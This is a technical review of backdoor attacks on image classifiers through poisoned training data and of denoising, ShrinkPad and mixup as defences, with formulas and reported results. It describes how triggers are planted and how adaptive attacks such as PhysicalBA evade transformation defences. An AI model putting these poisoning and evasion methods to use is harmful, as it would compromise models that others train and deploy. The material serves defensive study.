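# Input denoising and mixup as defences against backdoors planted in training data

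## How a backdoor is planted in training data and where a defender can act

An image classifier sorts images into a fixed list of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of images that people have already labelled. Few developers collect all of these images themselves, so anyone who can slip altered images into a shared or purchased dataset gains some influence over the models that others train on it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a chosen pattern, called the trigger, to a small fraction of the training images. The trained model then gives the attacker's answer whenever the trigger appears in a new image and behaves normally on all other images.

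Two of the least demanding proposed defences were developed for other purposes. Denoising, which is commonly used to clean up grainy photographs, might remove the trigger. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of images to improve its accuracy, might weaken the link between the trigger and the answer the attacker wants. Judging either defence requires some knowledge of what the attacker changes, what the network learns from the change, and when the defence acts.

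### From labelled images to a working backdoor

Take a classifier for traffic signs. Its training set consists of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, each an image and a label such as "stop" or "speed limit". The network $F_\theta$ turns an image into one probability per class, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers. Training looks for the parameters that make the total error on the labelled images small:

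$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(F_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The loss $L$ is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The training program takes a small random batch of images, computes which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss on that batch, adjusts the parameters slightly in that direction, and repeats. The developer then measures accuracy on images held back from training.

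This training procedure does not specify which features of an image the network should use. The network can lower its loss by using a red octagon to predict the label "stop", and any other pattern that reliably appears with a label works just as well.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) turned this into the now-standard patch attack. They copied training images of US stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, changed the label to "speed limit", and added the copies to the training set. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and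 photographed it, the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign networks, they also found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present, in effect acting as a detector for the square.

In *BadNets*, the attacker trains the network for the customer and can interfere with any part of the process. But control over the data alone is enough to plant a backdoor. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used images of glasses as triggers and reached an attack success rate of around 90% with 57 poisoned training images. Accuracy on normal test images stayed between 97.5% and 98%, about the same as without the attack.

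In their survey *Backdoor Learning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) call this situation the adoption of a third-party dataset. The attacker can alter only the data. The defender controls the dataset once it has arrived, the training schedule, the model, and the handling of new images. Denoising and mixup defend against poisoned data under this threat model, which limits what the attacker can change but not necessarily what the attacker knows. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) assume an attacker who knows the network's architecture and training procedure, reasoning that most developers use the same standard ones.

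A poisoning rate means little unless the reader knows what it is a share of, because researchers calculate it in different ways. Li and colleagues define it as the poisoned share of the whole training set. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) instead divides the number of poisoned images by the number of clean ones, so 10 poisoned images in a set of 100 give a rate of 11.1% rather than 10%. The difference is far larger when an attacker poisons only the target class, the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered images, and the rate is given as a share of that class. In *Reflection Backdoor*, Liu, Ma and colleagues poisoned 20% of the target class in each of several datasets, which was 3.16% of all training images in GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, and 0.91% in a set of Chinese ones.

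### Patch triggers and reflection triggers

A patch trigger replaces part of the image. If $t$ is an image containing the trigger, and $m$ is a mask equal to 1 where the trigger sits and 0 everywhere else, the poisoned image is

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot t,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Under the yellow square nothing of the original sign survives, and outside the square nothing changes.

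A reflection trigger imitates a photograph taken through window glass, where a faint second scene lies over the first. In its simplest form the poisoned image is

$$x' = x + \alpha r,$$

where $r$ is a second photograph and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Liu and colleagues draw $\alpha$ at random between 0.05 and 0.4 for this form, and they also use blurred and doubled reflections, which need a filter in place of the single number.

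Suppose a pixel of the stop sign has a brightness of 0.50, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A white patch over that pixel makes it 1.00, whatever it was before. A reflection with $\alpha = 0.2$ and a brightness of 0.60 at that pixel makes it $0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.62$. The patch completely replaces a few pixels, while the reflection shifts nearly all of them slightly and leaves the sign legible.

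Patch and reflection triggers differ in three ways that matter for the defences. A patch is local, while a reflection spreads over the whole image, so a method that searches for one suspicious region has something to find with a patch but very little with a reflection. A patch is usually the same block of pixels in every poisoned image, whereas Liu and colleagues vary the reflection from image to image, using a pool of photographs, so the network has to respond to reflections in general. A patch also tends to look artificial, while a reflection has the edges, shading and shapes of any other photograph. This last difference matters for denoising, which relies on the disturbance being different from the content worth keeping.

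Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark covering 20 attacks and 32 defences, sort the two attacks in much the same way. They class the *BadNets* patch as visible, local and static, and the reflection attack as invisible, global and dynamic. ("Invisible" here means that a person would not find the image suspicious. The reflection itself can often be seen.)

These properties can also be combined in other ways. Chen and colleagues also blended a single fixed pattern over entire images, making a trigger that is spread out but constant. Turner and colleagues made a faint patch by raising or lowering the existing pixel values in one corner instead of overwriting them. If a defence stops the yellow square but fails on reflections, it is impossible to tell from that comparison alone which of the three differences was responsible.

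### Wrong labels and correct labels

The yellow-square attack on stop signs is a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger to images of other classes and relabels them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and doesn't change any labels. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) makes the same distinction. For the traffic-sign classifier, a clean-label attacker would add yellow squares to training images of speed-limit signs, keep the label "speed limit", and later stick a yellow square on a stop sign.

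Wrong labels make an attack easier to discover. Turner and colleagues showed this with a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of which carried both a trigger and a false label. They trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ranked the whole training set by its loss on each image. About 20 of the roughly 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, and a person looking through them could easily see that those 20 were mislabelled.

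Correct labels make the attack weaker. The network can already recognise a speed-limit sign by its content, so a yellow square on the sign does little to help predict the label. When Turner and colleagues applied the ordinary patch attack to correctly labelled images only, it largely failed. Even with 25% of the target class poisoned, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one target class. They then made the poisoned images harder to recognise before adding the patch, either with small calculated distortions or with a generative model that moved the image slightly towards another class. This made the trigger more useful for predicting the label. The reflection attack of Liu and colleagues is also a clean-label attack, but it needs no such distortion.

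Even if a defender removes every trigger perfectly from the training images, the cleaned examples may still have wrong labels, depending on the type of attack. In a clean-label attack, a poisoned speed-limit sign becomes a speed-limit sign labelled "speed limit", which is a correct and useful example. If the attacker also distorted the image, as Turner and colleagues did, the example is difficult but still correct. In a dirty-label attack, a poisoned stop sign becomes a plain stop sign labelled "speed limit". If the training set has 1,000 correctly labelled stop signs and 100 poisoned copies, about 9% of the stop signs now have the wrong label. The backdoor is gone because no trigger remains to be learned, but the wrong labels may reduce accuracy on ordinary stop signs.

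Imperfect cleaning probably also matters more in the dirty-label case, because any remnant of the yellow square is the only feature that separates the 100 mislabelled stop signs from the 1,000 correctly labelled ones. Turner and colleagues note that training gives more weight to images on which the network does badly. These include the mislabelled signs, so training keeps pushing the network to rely on the remnant. A remnant on a correctly labelled sign has less influence because the rest of the image already predicts the label. In *DATAELIXIR*, a method for cleaning poisoned training sets, Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023) therefore clean each suspicious image and also try to recover its true label.

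### Three numbers for one defence

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues leave out images whose true class is the target class. Without that exclusion, a flawless defence on ten equally common classes would still show an attack success rate of about 10%. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. Poison accuracy is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to their true class after a defence. Wu and colleagues call this robust accuracy.

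A defence can do well on one of these and badly on another. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods that clean test images before a backdoored model classifies them. The results below are for German traffic signs and a *BadNets* trigger of 2 by 2 pixels. ShrinkPad shrinks the image and fills the margin. DataElixir (Zhou and colleagues) adds noise to images and reconstructs them with a generative model. Yu and colleagues ran it on test images only. BDMAE looks for a suspicious region and repaints it.

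| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Poison accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.31 | 100.00 | 5.70 |
| ShrinkPad | 41.84 | 3.30 | 41.78 |
| DataElixir | 94.38 | 2.49 | 41.73 |
| BDMAE | 97.50 | 0.30 | 97.72 |

The attack success rate is low with all three defences, but ShrinkPad achieves this by ruining the classifier's clean accuracy, so that it misreads most ordinary signs. DataElixir does well on both measures, but its poison accuracy is under 42%, which means more than half of the stickered signs still get a wrong answer, though no longer the attacker's. A car approaching a stop sign may be little safer reading it as "no entry" or "roundabout" than as "speed limit". Only BDMAE restores the right answer here, and the trigger is a small, fixed, local patch, which suits its method of finding and repainting a region.

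In the top row, the attack success rate of 100.00% and the poison accuracy of 5.70% add up to more than 100%, which also happens elsewhere in this literature. This is probably because poison accuracy includes test images from the target class, for which the attacker's answer is correct, while attack success rate excludes them. A poison accuracy of 5.70% in this table therefore means the model has no protection. Wu and colleagues calculate both figures over the same images, so theirs can never add up to more than 100%.

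### Where a defender can act

Li and colleagues compare a backdoor attack to opening a door with a key. The model must contain a backdoor, the test image must contain a trigger, and the two must match. A defender can interfere with any of these conditions. With denoising and mixup, the defender can act at three points in the model's lifecycle.

A defender can clean the training images before training starts. If this works, the network never trains on a yellow square paired with "speed limit", so it doesn't learn to connect them. If someone later puts a yellow square on a stop sign, the network will still classify it as a stop sign. Since the defender does not usually know which images are poisoned, the simplest version cleans them all, which also removes some detail from the unpoisoned ones. However, the cleaning only has to be done once, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the cleaned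 dataset can then be used to train any number of models.

A defender can also leave the poisoned images as they are and change the training. Mixup does this by blending images and averaging their labels in the same proportions, so the trigger appears faintly and with a diluted label. CutMix, a related method, replaces a rectangle of one image with the same rectangle from another. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists both among training-time defences that help dilute triggers. It also finds most training-time defences largely ineffective against clean-label attacks, so whether an attack is clean-label is worth checking in any experiment with mixup.

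The remaining option is to leave the model unchanged and clean each new image before the model classifies it. The backdoor stays in the network's parameters, so it still works on any image where the cleaning fails or someone forgets to apply it. However, this approach suits people who received a finished model and never had access to the training data. A developer who trains on a third-party dataset can use all three approaches, separately or together.

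*SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, sorts defences into pre-training, in-training and post-training. The word "purification" is used across these groups, which causes confusion. Zhou and colleagues use it for cleaning a training set. Yu and colleagues call their method "data purification" although it cleans only test images, for a model that already has the backdoor. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) uses "backdoor purification" to mean repairing a finished model's parameters. Of these, only cleaning the training images can prevent the network from learning the backdoor. A low attack success rate for a method that cleans test images isn't evidence that the method would protect a model trained on its output, because a trace of the trigger too faint to activate an existing backdoor might still be enough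 for a network to learn a new one.

An attacker may also know which defence to expect and design the attack around it, which is called an adaptive attack. For example, developers commonly train on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of their images, which can cut off or displace a trigger in one corner. Turner and colleagues therefore placed the pattern in all four corners, suitably mirrored, so that it stayed visible under crops and looked the same after a flip. Zhou and colleagues tested a subtler adaptation against their own method. They supposed that cleaning leaves a faint remnant of the trigger in the training images and that the network learns this remnant. The attacker then runs triggered test images through the same cleaning process to give them the same remnant. Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this succeeded on between 3.12%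 and 4.46% of test images.

That defence withstood that adaptation, but Li and colleagues report that later adaptive attacks bypassed almost all defences that rely on observed behaviour and have no mathematical guarantee. Denoising and mixup, in their usual forms, are defences of this kind.

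## Denoising with fixed image transformations

The simplest way to purify images is to apply one fixed transformation to all of them, without searching for a trigger or training a second network. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five such transformations against adversarial examples, but did not test them against backdoors. Adversarial examples are test images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, even though nobody tampered with its training.

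Other researchers later applied the idea to backdoors. In *DeepSweep*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) justified this by saying that adversarial examples and backdoor attacks have similar features. The resemblance is limited, because an adversarial example exploits a weakness the network already has, whereas the network has learned a backdoor trigger from many training images and may still recognise it in altered form.

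### How the transformations work

Total variation denoising replaces the image $x$ with an image $z$ that stays close to it but has smaller jumps between neighbouring pixels. The usual version chooses $z$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{p}(z_p - x_p)^2 + \lambda \sum_{p \sim q} |z_p - z_q|,$$

where $p \sim q$ means that two pixels are neighbours and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Guo and colleagues used a randomised variant that discards each pixel value with probability 0.5 and rebuilds the image from the rest.

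JPEG compression cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from uniform brightness to fine texture. It divides the strength $c$ of each pattern by a step size $q$ and rounds the result, so that the stored strength is

$$\hat{c} = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(c/q).$$

JPEG uses larger rounding steps for finer patterns, so faint fine detail rounds to zero. Guo and colleagues compressed images at quality 75 out of 100, where the standard steps for brightness range from 5 to 61 for pixel values from 0 to 255.

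Reducing pixel depth means allowing fewer brightness levels. Guo and colleagues chose 3 bits per colour, which gives eight levels, so a brightness $x$ between 0 and 1 becomes $z = \mathrm{round}(7x)/7$.

Image quilting rebuilds an image from small squares that the defender has collected from other, clean images. Guo and colleagues used a million squares of 5 by 5 pixels. For each position in the new image, the algorithm finds the $K$ squares closest in pixel values to the original image there, picks one of them at random, and joins overlapping squares along the seam where they differ least.

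Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings:

$$z(i,j) = \sum_{u,v} G_\sigma(u,v)\, x(i-u, j-v), \qquad G_\sigma(u,v) \propto e^{-(u^2+v^2)/2\sigma^2}.$$

A larger $\sigma$ spreads the average over more pixels. In SemPurify, Yu and colleagues use a tagging model to record what an image shows, apply a transformation such as blurring, and then use a generative model to restore the lost detail.

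*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) proposed ShrinkPad specifically for backdoors. It shrinks the image by a few pixels and places it at a random position on a black background of the original size. If a 32 by 32 image shrinks to 28 by 28, there are five possible positions in each direction, or 25 in all. The main setting is the number of pixels removed. The code example in *BackdoorBox* (2023), a toolbox for backdoor research, also uses four for 32-pixel images.

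### Three premises and three triggers

Denoising works as a defence only if a modest change to the image disables the trigger while leaving the content recognisable to the network. The transformation must do this without any information about the trigger.

This is more plausible for some triggers than for others. The table compares a white 4-by-4-pixel patch in one corner, a fixed noise pattern that raises or lowers every pixel by 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and a smooth reflection, like the one in the earlier stop-sign example, that brightens wide areas by 0.12 on the 0 to 1 scale. The entries follow from the formulas, with $\sigma = 1$ for the blur.

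| Transformation | White 4 by 4 patch | Full-image noise | Smooth reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Loses a little contrast | Mostly disappears | Stays |
| JPEG, quality 75 | Gets slightly rough edges | Loses its fine part | Stays |
| 3-bit depth | Stays white | Vanishes at some pixels, grows at others | Stays, with visible steps |
| Quilting | May turn into a similar white piece | Mostly gives way to clean texture | Probably stays, through pieces of similar brightness |
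| Gaussian blur | Becomes a soft bright spot | Falls to about 28% of its strength | Stays |
| ShrinkPad | Moves and shrinks slightly | Moves and blurs slightly | Moves with the scene |

With total variation denoising, a bright square of side $s$ on a flat background loses $4\lambda/s$ of its contrast, because the penalty for jumps grows with the square's perimeter while the penalty for changing its pixels grows with its area. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a single stray pixel loses 0.4, a 4 by 4 patch loses 0.1, and the same patch in an image corner loses 0.05 because two of its sides have no neighbours. Discarding half of the pixel values at random hardly helps, because the chance that all 16 of the patch's values in a given colour channel disappear is 1 in 65,536.

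Blurring is similarly weak against the patch. When the patch is in the middle of an image, its central pixels keep about 88% of their contrast with the background, and its corner pixels keep about 49%.

JPEG compression works well on faint noise because most of the noise is fine patterns with strengths around 8, which round to zero when the step size is 30 or 60. The reflection survives compression because it changes the uniform brightness of a whole block by about 245 in the same units, where the step is only 8. Reducing pixel depth is less useful than it looks because it preserves the average shift over many pixels. A shift of 8 moves only about 22% of pixels to a new level, but each of those moves by a full step of 36.

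These calculations show how the image changes, but not whether the trigger still activates the backdoor. Li and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 backdoor whose trigger was a 3 by 3 square. Moving the square by two or three pixels in the test images reduced the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the square's grey pixels also weakened the attack, but brightening them did not. Random noise with a standard deviation of 20, on the 0 to 255 scale, reduced clean accuracy to 36.4% and left the attack success rate at 100%. Random changes of hue, contrast, brightness and saturation also left it at 100%.

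A patch backdoor can therefore depend heavily on the patch's position and tolerate a lot of noise. Of the six transformations above, only ShrinkPad moves the patch.

The evidence on full-image patterns is mixed. Li and colleagues used a single faint pattern as a trigger, calculated to disturb a network's answers on many images. ShrinkPad reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 12.4% on one network and 6.2% on another. Qiu and colleagues tested a different faint perturbation and found that the attack still had a 73.5% success rate after ShrinkPad. A reflection should be less fragile when the attacker varies it across the training images, because shifting a reflection by a few pixels only produces another reflection.

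How well a network recognises the content of transformed images depends largely on how the developer trained it. The network used by Guo and colleagues reached about 76% accuracy on ordinary images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Even after they retrained it on transformed images, its accuracy on images without an attack was 66.3% with total variation denoising and 69.7% with quilting. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, adds that total variation denoising slows classification because it solves an optimisation problem for every image.

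Fixed transformations can best separate a trigger from image content when the trigger is faint noise, which is finer than most of what identifies an object. A white patch has strong edges, but so do the border and lettering of a stop sign. A reflection has the same mixture of broad shapes and edges as the scene behind it, so a filter strong enough to erase it would also erase similar parts of the scene. *Mask and Restore* (2023), which introduced BDMAE, notes that blur and ShrinkPad sometimes disable triggers but do not remove them, and that large triggers call for transformations strong enough to reduce clean accuracy.

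### Transforming test images only

Transforming only test images is easier, because the transformation only has to stop the trigger from activating the backdoor already in the network. The original ShrinkPad study reported good results with this approach.

Li and colleagues trained two networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10. Poisoned images with a 3 by 3 square made up 25% of the training set. Shrinking test images by four pixels reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 1.6% on VGG-19 and 1.5% on ResNet-34. Clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 87.6% on VGG-19 and from 94.1% to 91.4% on ResNet-34. Shrinking by only two pixels left attack success rates of 22.7% and 14.9%, respectively.

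Mirroring the test image worked even better against this square, cutting attack success to near 1% and clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. But mirroring did nothing against Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, whose trigger is symmetrical. The attack's success rate stayed above 95%, while ShrinkPad reduced it to less than 5%.

Later studies found that ShrinkPad had a much larger downside. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025), *Lite-BD* (2026) and Yu and colleagues (October 2026) all tested it as a baseline for their own defences. The table shows their results for *BadNets* patches on CIFAR-10. In all four studies, the attack success rate without a defence was 100%.

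| Study | Clean accuracy, no defence (%) | Clean accuracy, ShrinkPad (%) | Attack success rate, ShrinkPad (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ResNet-34 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 1.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | 91.24 | 84.51 | 13.37 |
| *Lite-BD* | 95.0 | 69.9 | 49.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | 88.41 | 57.99 | 2.85 |

Differences in training probably explain much of the spread in clean accuracy. Li and colleagues padded their clean training images by four pixels and cropped them at random, so their network was trained on shifted images with blank edges. A network trained without such images is likely to do worse on ShrinkPad's output.

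Yu and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. Poison accuracy with ShrinkPad was 57.85%, almost the same as clean accuracy. ShrinkPad had disabled the patch, and nearly all remaining errors came from the network's difficulty with shrunken images. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, clean accuracy fell less, from 84.58% to 71.79%, while attack success fell from 97.13% to 1.07%.

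ShrinkPad's clear advantage is speed. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) measured it at 3 to 5 milliseconds per image, though poison accuracy varied widely between attacks and datasets.

Qiu and colleagues searched more broadly, applying 71 transformations, one at a time, to the test images of three backdoored networks. The three triggers were a visible perturbation in a corner, a faint perturbation across the image, and a watermark. They discarded any transformation that brought clean accuracy below 70% on any network and ranked the others by average attack success rate.

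The best single transformation among 71 candidates, a random combination of shifting, rotating and scaling, still left an average attack success rate of 58.3%. The top six were three spatial distortions and three versions of the median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its surroundings. JPEG compression, Gaussian blur and reduced pixel depth were also candidates but did not make the top six.

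Applying all six together helped more but damaged the images badly. Attack success for the watermark fell from 100% to 36%, while clean accuracy fell from 96% to 40%.

Qiu and colleagues also tested ShrinkPad on eight attacks, using 200 triggered images for each. It reduced the success rate of attacks with plain square patches to between 1.5% and 13% on three datasets, but the attacks with watermarks still succeeded 99.5% and 100% of the time. The attack with a perturbation in the corner still succeeded 98.5% of the time, so a small trigger that is always in the same place can evidently survive ShrinkPad.

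### Transforming training images as well

A defender who controls the training data can apply the same transformation before training and before each prediction. Guo and colleagues found that this greatly improved protection against adversarial examples. When they applied quilting only at test time, their network classified roughly 30% to 40% of attacked images correctly. After they also trained the network on quilted images, the defence stopped 80% to 90% of attacks, because the network had adapted to the odd appearance of quilted images.

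However, their training images contained no attack. In a poisoned training set, the transformation applies to the trigger too. If the defender blurs every image, each white patch becomes a bright spot in the same corner, still paired with the attacker's label. The network can learn to associate that spot with the label. At test time, the same blur turns a new white patch into the same bright spot, which activates the backdoor.

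Making the transformations random doesn't solve this problem. Guo and colleagues valued transformations that were random and hard to differentiate, because an attacker searching for an adversarial example usually needs to calculate how each pixel affects the model's output. The 2020 survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* describes how attackers can get around this defence by using a neural network to approximate the transformations, which makes the calculation possible. An attacker who poisons training data doesn't need this calculation, because ordinary training adapts the network to whatever remains of the trigger.

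Li and colleagues in effect tested this defence, though they designed it as an attack. They trained networks on poisoned data while randomly mirroring, shrinking and padding the images. In the evaluation they transformed the clean training images too, so that the network would not simply learn ShrinkPad's black border as a new trigger. A defender who applied random mirroring and ShrinkPad to the whole dataset would train the network in the same way. When they then applied ShrinkPad to the test images, the attack success rate for the patch was 100% on both networks, because the transformations had taught the networks to recognise the patch in many positions.

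This attack also worked when Li and colleagues printed a few triggered pictures and photographed them from different distances. The network with the strengthened backdoor gave the attacker's answer for every photograph, while the ordinary *BadNets* network gave it for none. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) is a shorter account of the attack, which later comparisons call PhysicalBA.

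In the October 2026 comparison by Yu and colleagues, ShrinkPad left PhysicalBA with an attack success rate of 91.14% on CIFAR-10, and poison accuracy was only 17.50%. On Imagenette, ShrinkPad raised the attack success rate from 69.09% to 85.26%, probably because the transformed test images were closer to the images the backdoor was trained on. Clean accuracy hardly changed on either dataset, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would wrongly conclude that ShrinkPad was working unusually well.

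The German traffic signs were an exception, where ShrinkPad reduced PhysicalBA's success rate to 3.04% but also cut clean accuracy from 97.88% to 43.87%. This suggests that the network had not learned to handle shrinking and padding of that strength. Li and colleagues had found a similar limit in their own tests, where the strengthened attack stopped working well once the defender shrank images by more than the attacker had during training. A defender could therefore try a stronger setting, though this would further reduce clean accuracy and an attacker could prepare for it.

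Training on transformed images is much safer if the images are known to be clean. Qiu and colleagues trained a backdoored network for five more passes over 10,000 clean images altered by their six best transformations, then applied three of the six to test images. Across eight attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 95.4% to 5.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.7% to 83.1%.

Both steps contributed. Retraining alone eliminated the watermark attack on a set of celebrity photographs, but a square-patch attack on the same photographs still succeeded 100% of the time. The defence depends on trustworthy images, which a developer with only a third-party dataset may not have.

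### The trade-off and an attempt to avoid it

Chen and colleagues argue that weak results are a consequence of the general approach. They applied ShrinkPad at increasing strength to a network with a *BadNets* backdoor and found that attack success and clean accuracy fell together. They also proved a limit on how much any transformation can change a network's answers:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(x) - F(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2 \le 2\alpha\sqrt{K}\; W_1(\mu, \tilde{\mu}).$$

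Here $F(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities, $\tilde{x}$ is the transformed image, and $K$ is the number of classes. $W_1$ measures how far the transformation moves the network's internal features across all the images together, and $\alpha$ depends on how closely each transformed image is tied to its original. If the features of triggered images barely move, the network's predictions barely change, and it still predicts the attacker's class. A defender who does not know which images carry a trigger has to move the features of every image, including the clean ones.

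The inequality supports only part of this argument. Because it is an upper limit, it shows that a transformation with too little effect on the features must fail, but not that a stronger one will succeed. It also allows a transformation to change the features of triggered images a lot and those of clean images very little. Displacing a patch came close to this in the original ShrinkPad study, where attack success on ResNet-34 fell by 98.5 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2.7.

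Chen and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off with REFINE, a defence that shuffles the class labels so that, for example, the answer "roundabout" now stands for "stop". A second network then learns to alter each image so that the backdoored network gives the reassigned answer. Because the backdoored network no longer has to classify the altered stop sign as a stop sign, the second network can change the image, and any trigger in it, much more drastically.

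On CIFAR-10, REFINE reduced the attack success rate of BadNets from 100% to 0.78%, while clean accuracy fell only from 91.24% to 90.43%. It reduced the attack success rate of PhysicalBA to 1.69%. In a separate test without the shuffled labels, the attack success rate of BadNets was 70.76%, so the result depends on the shuffling.

It also makes that result harder to interpret. If the trigger survives and the backdoored network still outputs "speed limit", the defender's shuffled list maps that output to some other class. The attack then counts as a failure, even though the stop sign may still get a wrong label. Poison accuracy would show how often triggered images get the correct label, but the main comparisons in *REFINE* report only clean accuracy and attack success rate.

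REFINE also takes more computation than a fixed transformation because the defender has to train the second network. In the main version, this training requires access to the internals of the backdoored model and a set of clean images, which need no labels. With only a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images available for this training, clean accuracy fell to 83.93%.

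## How mixup and CutMix act on a trigger

Mixup and CutMix combine several training images and their labels, whereas blurring, compression and ShrinkPad alter one image at a time and leave its label unchanged. Developers use mixup and CutMix only during training, so the trained network receives test images unmixed, with any trigger at full strength.

### Blending whole images

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, take two random training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ and train the network on

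$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j,$$

where each label $y$ is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. With $\lambda = 0.7$, a speed-limit sign and a stop sign become a double exposure labelled 70% "speed limit" and 30% "stop".

Each blend uses a new $\lambda$ drawn at random from $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$. At $\alpha = 1$, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A smaller $\alpha$ mostly gives blends in which one image dominates, and a larger $\alpha$ gives more even blends.

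The version for $k$ images is

$$\tilde{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \tilde{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i y_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i = 1.$$

The weights usually come from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two weights. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) sets the distribution's parameters to 1, which makes every combination of weights equally likely. The same group's longer paper, *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), gives each of the $k$ mixed images the weight $1/k$.

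Zhang and colleagues designed mixup to improve accuracy on new images and to stop networks from memorising wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the test error of one network from 5.6% to 4.2%. When they replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones, the network memorised nearly all of the random labels under ordinary training, and its final test error was 16.6%. With mixup at $\alpha = 8$, its predictions differed from 86% of those labels, and its test error was 6.4%.

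This may help less against dirty-label attacks, even though they also rely on wrong labels. A network has to memorise random wrong labels one by one because they have nothing in common, but it can learn the wrong labels in a backdoor attack as a single rule because they all come with the same trigger.

### Replacing part of an image

CutMix, which Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) introduced in *CutMix*, pastes a rectangle from one image into another:

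$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda) y_B.$$

The mask $M$ is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere. For an image of width $W$ and height $H$, the rectangle measures $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ by $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, so it covers a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the image. On a 32 by 32 image, $\lambda = 0.75$ gives a rectangle of 16 by 16 pixels.

The centre of the box can fall anywhere in the image, so part of the box may hang over the edge. The algorithm drops the overhang and recalculates $\lambda$ from the area it pasted. A 16 by 16 box centred on a corner pastes only 8 by 8 pixels, so the first image keeps about 94% of the label.

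Yun and colleagues designed CutMix to train networks to recognise objects from partial views. On ImageNet, CutMix reduced a standard network's error from 23.68% to 21.40%, while mixup reduced it to 22.58%.

The same experiments include two related methods. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) introduced one of them, Cutout, which blanks out a square at a random position in the image and leaves the label unchanged. On CIFAR-10 the square measures 16 by 16 pixels and may extend past the image's edge.

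MaxUp, from Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*, makes $m$ randomly altered copies of each image and trains only on the copy with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{i \le m} L(x'_i, \theta)\Big].$$

The copies can come from any method, including cutout and CutMix. (*DP-InstaHide* describes MaxUp as choosing the copy with the lowest loss, which contradicts this formula.)

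### Does mixing dilute the trigger?

In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia and colleagues propose that a poisoning attack depends on a small set of altered images, and that mixing these with other images, most of them clean, dilutes their effect. How much dilution this gives depends on the poisoning rate. If a share $\rho$ of the whole training set is poisoned, the share of $k$-way blends with at least one poisoned image is

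$$1 - (1-\rho)^k.$$

The reflection attack on German traffic signs poisoned 3.16% of all training images. The table shows what mixing does at that rate.

| Training images | Share containing a poisoned image | Average weight of the poisoned content in those images |
|---|---|---|
| Unmixed | 3.16% | 100% |
| Two-way blends | 6.2% | 51% |
| Four-way blends | 12% | 26% |

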